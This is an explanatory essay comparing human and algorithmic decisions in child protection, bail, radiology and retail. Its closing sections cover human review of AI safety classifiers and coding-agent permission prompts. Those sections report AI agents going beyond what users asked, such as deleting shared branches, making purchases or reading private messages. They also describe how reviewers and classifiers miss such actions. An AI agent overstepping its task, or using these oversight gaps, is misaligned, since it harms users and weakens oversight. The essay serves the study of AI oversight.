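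Choosing better which families to visit can reduce harm to children even if the number of investigations stays the same. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reported children would be injured without a visit, that a visit prevents half of these injuries, and that the agency can visit 30 families. If those families include 3 of the 10 children, 8.5 children will be injured on average (7 not visited and 1.5 visited). If they include 5 of the 10, the average falls to 7.5 (5 not visited and 2.5 visited).

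The trial found signs of such an improvement. Among children the agency did not investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, a difference of borderline significance. Investigators, who did not see the score themselves, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what the score omitted. The teams' notes partly support this. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

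This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. The researchers chose the lists of words themselves, and the notes varied a lot in quality. The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to consider the family's history. If so, a checklist might have worked as well.

The score did not make these teams more likely to investigate the children it ranked highest, so by the usual measures they hardly relied on it. An agency that judged the tool by how often teams agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had failed.

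### What the score would have done alone

The law ruled out a group in which the score decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened:

1. Take the families without a visible score and rank them by the score that the computer had calculated for them.
2. Assume that the score would have investigated the top 30%, the same share as the teams.
3. Where the team and the score agree, use the harm that occurred.
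4. Where only the team chose to investigate, assume that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, and again use the harm that occurred.
5. Where only the score would have investigated, subtract an assumed benefit of a visit, R, but never go below the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

For example, if R is 0.5, a child with an index of 0.8 whom only the score would have chosen counts as 0.3. The fourth step deliberately favours the score by treating every investigation that only the team wanted as useless. With these assumptions, the score alone can't do worse than the unaided teams.

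Even so, teams that could see the score did better than this best case for any realistic value of R (below 1 standard deviation), but the difference could be due to chance. The paper's claim that people and the score together would outperform the score alone is therefore more a reasonable guess than a finding. If some investigations harm families, the calculation isn't quite a best case, since the score might then have spared children a harmful visit.

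The estimate also applies only to this score, which predicts foster care. A model trained to predict injuries, or how much a visit would help, might do better on its own.

The researchers also asked whether the county should have made investigation mandatory above some score, as Allegheny does. Among uninvestigated children who scored 20, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score and only about 0.1 above when they could. A mandatory rule could therefore have prevented much less additional harm once teams had the tool, although the difference between the two groups is also only borderline significant.

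### A pretrial score in Wisconsin and Utah

The Public Safety Assessment is an American pretrial score that rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. In preliminary data on 1,891 first hearings, giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

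Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of these data. In a second trial, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, studied 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. The table shows the percentage of cases with each combination of decision and recommendation. "Release" means release without cash bail, and the Utah figures in the second row come from subtracting the others from 100:

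| Decision | Dane, no score | Dane, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, as recommended | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| No release, as recommended | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
| Release against the recommendation | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Cash bail despite a recommendation to release | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |

Agreement with the score rose from 70% to 76% in Dane County and from 42% to 48% in Utah. The share of defendants released rose from 18% to 24% in Utah but hardly changed in Dane County. The Utah judges had been much harsher than the score, so moving towards it made them more lenient. The Dane County judge had been harsher than the score in some cases and more lenient in others, so the changes cancelled out.

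To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with the missing outcomes of defendants who were not released. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or by imposing bail on someone who would have appeared. The researchers could count the first error from the records. The rate of the second error is the share of all defendants who would appear if released, minus the share who were released and did appear. The share who would appear if released is unknown, but random assignment should make it the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

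In the preliminary Dane County data, when the judge didn't have the score, 23.1% of all defendants were released and then missed court, and 51.6% were released and didn't miss court. With the score, the figures were 23.3% and 51.1%. Total errors were therefore less than one percentage point higher with the score, a difference well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no improvement in accuracy.

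They also found that following the score's recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by imposing bail on people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge. In a mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, most bail judges did worse than an algorithm, but the researchers there compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A score can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more errors if its threshold for recommending bail is too low.

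Grimon and Mills point out that the Dane County trial had only one judge, so its result could reflect that judge's habits. Utah's result is harder to interpret as good or bad. Imai and colleagues show that this depends on how harmful one considers cash bail and a new crime. In general, the more harmful one considers bail itself, the better the decisions with the score look.

### Radiologists and AI predictions

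In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to read past patients' chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

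Suppose a finding is present in half of all patients, and the radiologist estimates its probability at 60% (odds of 1.5) while the AI system estimates it at 90% (odds of 9). If the two readings are independent, the combined odds are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, or about 93%. If the AI system has already used everything the radiologist saw, the right answer is 90%. A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI system half its proper weight multiplies 1.5 by the square root of 9 and gets odds of 4.5, or about 82%, which is too low in either case.

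*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people update their beliefs, also estimates that the radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight. It uses the original experiment's data, so it is a check on the analysis and not a new trial.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) used the same data to study calibration. The 227 radiologists agreed with a panel of five experts 90.1% of the time without AI predictions and 90.6% with them. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. Being one standard deviation better calibrated was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average gain.

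This is one of the few results on calibration and the use of advice among professionals, but it is a correlation, and it depends on the measure of calibration. Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence with their overall accuracy. When he used the stricter expected calibration error instead, the association was smaller and could be due to chance.

In ordinary hospital work, radiologists' reliance on an AI system appears to have grown. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the scans the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. In Kentucky and Virginia, by contrast, the effect of a risk score on judges faded.

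One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can look at a flagged scan again and often see whether the software was right, which a judge can't do with a risk score. But the hospital did not introduce the software at random, and the radiologists' monthly workloads nearly doubled over the same period, so some of the extra agreement could come from less careful checking. Patient mortality did not change.

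Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital should usually give each case to either a person or the AI system, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI predictions. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, argued for a similar separation of roles in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the radiology society RSNA (2025).

### Feedback for store managers

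The trials in courts and child protection varied only whether officials saw a score. A study at the fashion retailer Zara is more relevant to feedback. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined how closely managers followed a system's recommended price cuts during clearance sales. They describe distrust of such tools as a major obstacle because it leads managers to stick to what they already do.

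The data came from seven clearance campaigns. The business school IESE reports that showing managers feedback on their revenue in an easier-to-interpret form increased adherence among those who had ignored the tool most. According to UCLA Anderson Review, managers for countries where Zara owned the stores had already begun to consider the newly displayed measure, and their adherence rose only slightly. The improvement came from changing the information on the screen rather than from a better pricing model.

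This is encouraging because working professionals changed their behaviour after feedback on results that mattered to their employer. But the feedback was about revenue rather than calibration, and adherence rose while the figures were on the screen, so we can't tell whether managers would keep following the tool without them.

### Discriminatory recommendations

Relying on bad recommendations does harm, and officials may not notice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They followed the two systems equally often, and their oversight did not stop the discriminatory one from producing discriminatory results. Choices made with the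 fair system showed less gender bias but still reflected participants' own prejudices.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) first said that overseers largely ignored the advice. Its later account (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow one system as the other. Both descriptions can be right. Gaudeul and colleagues report that decisions matched the advice 55% of the time. If each decision was between two options, that is little more than chance agreement, so overseers may hardly have relied on either system.

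Discrimination is also hard to detect from single cases. Suppose a system compares 100 pairs of equally qualified men and women and recommends the man in 65 of them. Each recommendation looks reasonable because both candidates are qualified. The bias is visible only across many pairs, and a manager who fills a few posts a year will never see enough of them. In interviews, participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some might not have overridden a biased recommendation even if they had noticed the bias.

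### Why the Colorado teams gained and most bail judges did worse

The two results are easier to reconcile because they come from different comparisons. The Colorado researchers compared teams that had a score with teams that didn't, while those in the mid-Atlantic city compared judges who had a score with the algorithm alone. Officials can do better with a score than without one and still do worse than the algorithm alone, so the Colorado result doesn't show that the teams used scores better than the bail judges did.

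The choice of outcome also favoured the Colorado teams. The Colorado score predicted foster care, but the researchers judged decisions by hospital visits. In the bail study, the algorithm predicted misconduct, the same outcome used to judge decisions. The Colorado teams could also consider whether visiting the family would help, which the score did not predict. The score alone would probably have looked much stronger if success had meant identifying the children most likely to enter foster care.

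Both the Colorado teams and the bail judges had useful information that the algorithms lacked, but the Colorado teams could more easily tell what that information was. They had been trained on what the score used and knew it left out the new report. In the laboratory, people predicted demand better when they knew which facts an algorithm used. Most of the bail judges made worse predictions when they departed from what the recorded facts implied.

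Group discussion may have helped too, since each Colorado team had to persuade all its members, whereas a judge decides alone. The estimated benefit was somewhat greater in larger teams, but this could be due to chance, and team sizes weren't randomly assigned. The teams in Douglas County also discussed each case together, and transcripts show that they mostly explained the score away when they disagreed with it. The tool may still have helped them, because in the Colorado trial the score improved decisions without making teams follow it, and such an effect would be hard to see in a transcript of any single meeting.

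## Human review of automated safety checks in AI deployment

Companies that deploy AI systems often add a safety check, usually a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as "safe" and "dangerous". The classifier examines a user's message, a system's answer or an AI agent's proposed action. A person may then approve the item, block it or escalate it to someone else. This decision resembles a call worker's choice to screen a report in or out, but the reviewer may face hundreds of items a day and have only seconds for each.

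### What the reviewer sees

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete a folder. If the programmer sees only the command, she judges it without help. If she also sees that a classifier rates the command 85% likely to be dangerous, she can follow the rating or override it. Researchers can measure how much she relies on the rating by comparing her decisions with those of programmers who didn't see one. Some systems instead use the classifier as a filter and ask her only about the commands it flags. She can then treat each request as a warning, but only if she knows about the filter.

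A study of unaided reviewers can show how often people notice danger, but not whether they would follow a classifier, because the reviewers never saw its output.

### Anthropic's test with planted commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before most commands. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode", in which a classifier makes these decisions, the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor.

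The testers worked in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage. Testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the prompts were the point. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. Its figures imply these combinations:

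| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Blocking every command that either one stopped would have brought the total to 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A human reviewer adds most by catching what the classifier misses, but the testers blocked 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Perhaps both missed some commands because those commands looked harmless.

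Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the later figure may also include a larger share of careless testers, because people who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared.

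A catch rate also doesn't show how well a reviewer avoids false alarms, since a reviewer who blocked every command would catch all the harmful ones. The article doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% for the classifier on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, so the classifier's catch rate evidently doesn't come from blocking nearly everything.

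Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. Programmers working on their own projects might read more carefully, or less carefully if they have a deadline. The gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that these conditions probably don't explain all of it, though the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The experiment compares the testers' judgement with the classifier's, as Meehl compared experts with statistical predictions. No tester saw the classifier's verdict, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether people would heed its warnings.

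### Other evidence on the classifier

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic earlier reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some of those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing with a miss rate as high as 81%. More than a third of the actions in that testing fell beyond the classifier's scope.

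Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about deliberate attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

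The closest independent experiment is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in everyday tasks. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

One group decided on all 18 actions, including seven that were unrequested and deserved a refusal. For another group, a language model approved eight routine actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This raised the share of decisions that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%. If people had treated being asked as a warning, they should have refused more often. But they approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything.

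Participants in Yan's experiment refused far more than Anthropic's testers did, but the tasks were very different. Some of the unrequested actions were welcome. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is not a mistake if they wanted the call made.

Yan also let a group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that decided on everything, but felt just as much in control.

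### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. It sees the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading. The rate alone can't establish this, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention.

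The contrast with plans suggests that people examine some requests more closely than others. But a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would build, and users may reject it because they want something different. They also see far fewer plans than commands.

Many users no longer decide case by case. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. These users have overruled the safety procedure in advance, and an approval rate would not include that choice.

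Survey results are similar. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third reported becoming less careful over time. Respondents were more careful when a request was unexpected or when the agent wanted to change or delete something.

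Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully apparently don't always review actions with the same care. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code won't reveal it.

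Developers who knew about the risks didn't review agents' actions more carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review. The survey can't show that knowing about incidents made anyone careless, but it gives companies reason to doubt that a warning about past incidents will be enough to make people review carefully.

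### Why most alerts are false

In an invented example, AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A check catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only 9 of its 109 alerts, or about 8%, are real. The check classifies about 99% of all actions correctly, yet a reviewer who dismisses every alert will be right on 92% of them. The first ten alerts she sees have a 40% chance of all being false.

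Dismissing every flag can still be a bad policy. Blocking every flagged action would stop 9 dangerous actions and 100 harmless ones, which is worthwhile if letting a dangerous action through is more than about 11 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Losing a company's customer database is surely more than 11 times as bad. A reviewer who judges the check by how often it is right will reach the wrong conclusion, as did the people in the lottery experiments who learned to prefer the adviser that was right more often.

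The threshold for an alert changes what the reviewer sees. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage, which leans towards blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. Together they wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. Applied to the same 10,000 invented actions, these rates give:

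| Check | False alerts | Dangerous actions caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 849 | 9.3 | 1% |
| Both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

The first stage alone flags one more dangerous action than the two stages together, but it raises 858 alerts instead of 48. Suppose a person has to confirm every alert before it blocks anything, and that people are as inattentive to alerts as Anthropic's testers were to prompts. With 48 alerts, the reviewer might confirm 17% of the dangerous ones and stop 1.4 of the 10 dangerous actions. With 858 alerts, the reviewer might confirm 5% and stop only 0.5. Blocking automatically after both stages would stop 8.3. Reviewers who know that a classifier has raised an alarm would probably do better than the testers, who saw no warning, but how much better is unknown.

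*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes attention as a limited resource, some of which is used by each alert. In Turan's mathematical model, protection at first improves as the system refers more actions to the reviewer, then worsens as the reviewer tires. The model has not yet been checked against the behaviour of real reviewers.

### Reviewers who see flags and scores

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tried out a model that flagged toxic comments for the moderators of one Reddit forum, who decided whether to remove them. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that people can abandon a check altogether when too many of its alerts are false.

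Lai and colleagues then tested having people decide in advance which comments a model could be trusted to judge, instead of reviewing alerts one by one. 240 online workers wrote keyword rules to make that decision, and some of them could see the model's verdicts as they worked. On comments similar to those the model had learned from, the rules and model together flagged more accurately than the model alone or keyword rules alone. On comments from another source, the combination was more accurate than the model alone but less accurate than keyword rules alone.

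Reviewers can also follow flags more over time, as the radiologists who checked scans for blood clots did. But visible advice can mislead experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer.

Many companies now use language models to rate whether content is harmful, and reviewers need to know how much to trust these ratings. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested six general-purpense language models on seven sets of safety questions, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. On average, the models were 94% confident and 74% accurate. One wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, while another missed 54% of harmful ones, so the meaning of an AI flag can vary greatly between models.

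A balanced test, in which half of the items are harmful, also makes flags look more trustworthy than they are in use. In Hu's tests, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless items and missed about 19% of harmful ones. At those error rates, 89% of its flags are correct when half of the items are harmful, but fewer than 1% would be correct if one item in 1,000 were harmful.

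Companies can use a model's confidence to decide which items people should review. Hu found that models were wrong on 26% of all items, but on 15% of the half where they were most confident. They were therefore wrong on about 37% of the other half. If people reviewed that half and got 20% of it wrong, the overall error rate would fall to 17.5%. If they accepted the models' verdicts, it would stay at 26%. Hu did not test human reviewers, so the actual gain is unknown.

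Correcting the models' confidence scores made them 2.8 to 6 times better calibrated without changing any verdict or the ranking of items by certainty. This would help a reviewer who reads the scores, but a company that always reviews the least certain half would still review the same items.

None of these studies measures how much a safety classifier's score changes the decisions of people reviewing individual actions or messages. An experiment could measure this by planting dangerous items, as Anthropic did, and showing the classifier's score to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers.

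### Time, blame and private information

Each refusal delays the programmer immediately, while the harm it might prevent is unlikely and may come much later. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that close review defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Prompts can also be impossible to judge in the time available. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

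Responsibility seems to make people more cautious. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who were willing to give AI systems less independence on tasks where the developers were responsible for the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. But in Wu and colleagues' own survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. Fear of blame may depend on whether anyone could later trace the harm to a particular approval. A programmer may be the only person who knows she approved her own agent's command, while a moderator who lets a threat through leaves a record under her name.

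The best reason to ask a person is that they have information the classifier lacks, as users of coding agents do. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up my branches" knows whether she means the copies on her own computer or those her colleagues share, but the classifier has to infer it.

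This suggests asking the user about her intention rather than whether a line of code is dangerous. A prompt could say, "This will delete 14 branches that your team shares. Did you want that?" In Balakrishnan's demand experiments, people made better use of their own knowledge when they could see which facts the algorithm lacked, and this prompt would have a similar purpose. It would not help when neither the user nor the classifier understands what the command does.

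### Failures that reviewers never learn about

Feedback can teach people when to trust a model, as the coloured-dot experiment showed, but participants there learned the right answer after every trial. Reviewers of safety checks seldom do:

| Decision | If the action was dangerous | If the action was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Damage may appear much later, and nobody may connect it with the approval | The work continues |
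| Block | No damage occurs, so the danger may never be confirmed | No damage occurs, but someone may complain about the delay |

A reviewer who blocks something often can't tell whether she prevented harm, and the work she approves usually continues without trouble. Someone who approves everything will therefore have nearly the same experience as a careful reviewer, apart from fewer complaints, until something goes badly wrong.

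In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw the work of AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. For oversight, this is the most important kind of poor calibration, because a reviewer who feels equally sure about every approval has no reason to recheck the mistaken ones.

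Actions that the check passes are even harder to learn from. In the invented example, one of the 9,891 unflagged actions is dangerous. If the company inspected 500 of them at random, it would have about a 5% chance of finding the dangerous one. In Wu's survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have no organised record to inspect.

Planting known dangerous items avoids the problem because the company already knows the right answer. Anthropic used this method to measure its testers. A company could also use it for calibration feedback, by asking reviewers how sure they are that they would notice a dangerous command and then showing them how many planted ones they stopped. If the planted items were easier to spot than real ones, the results would make reviewers overconfident. Reviewers who know about the tests might also block more harmless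 actions, so the feedback would need to include their false alarms.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many in hiring, public benefits and the courts. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the Act expects overseers to be able to:

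- watch for anomalies and interpret the system's output correctly
- remain alert to automation bias and overreliance
- intervene in the system's operation
- disregard, override or reverse its output

These duties don't apply yet. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

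The power to override is the easiest of these requirements to check, since an inspector can see whether the override button works. Alertness to automation bias is much harder to check or produce. Most people in Cau and Spano's experiment were still overconfident just after reading a summary of their own overconfidence, and developers who knew about incidents with agents were, if anything, less careful with approvals. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Unless a company tests its reviewers, it won't know whether they would stop one in seven dangerous actions or six in seven, even if it has trained them about automation bias and given them working override buttons.
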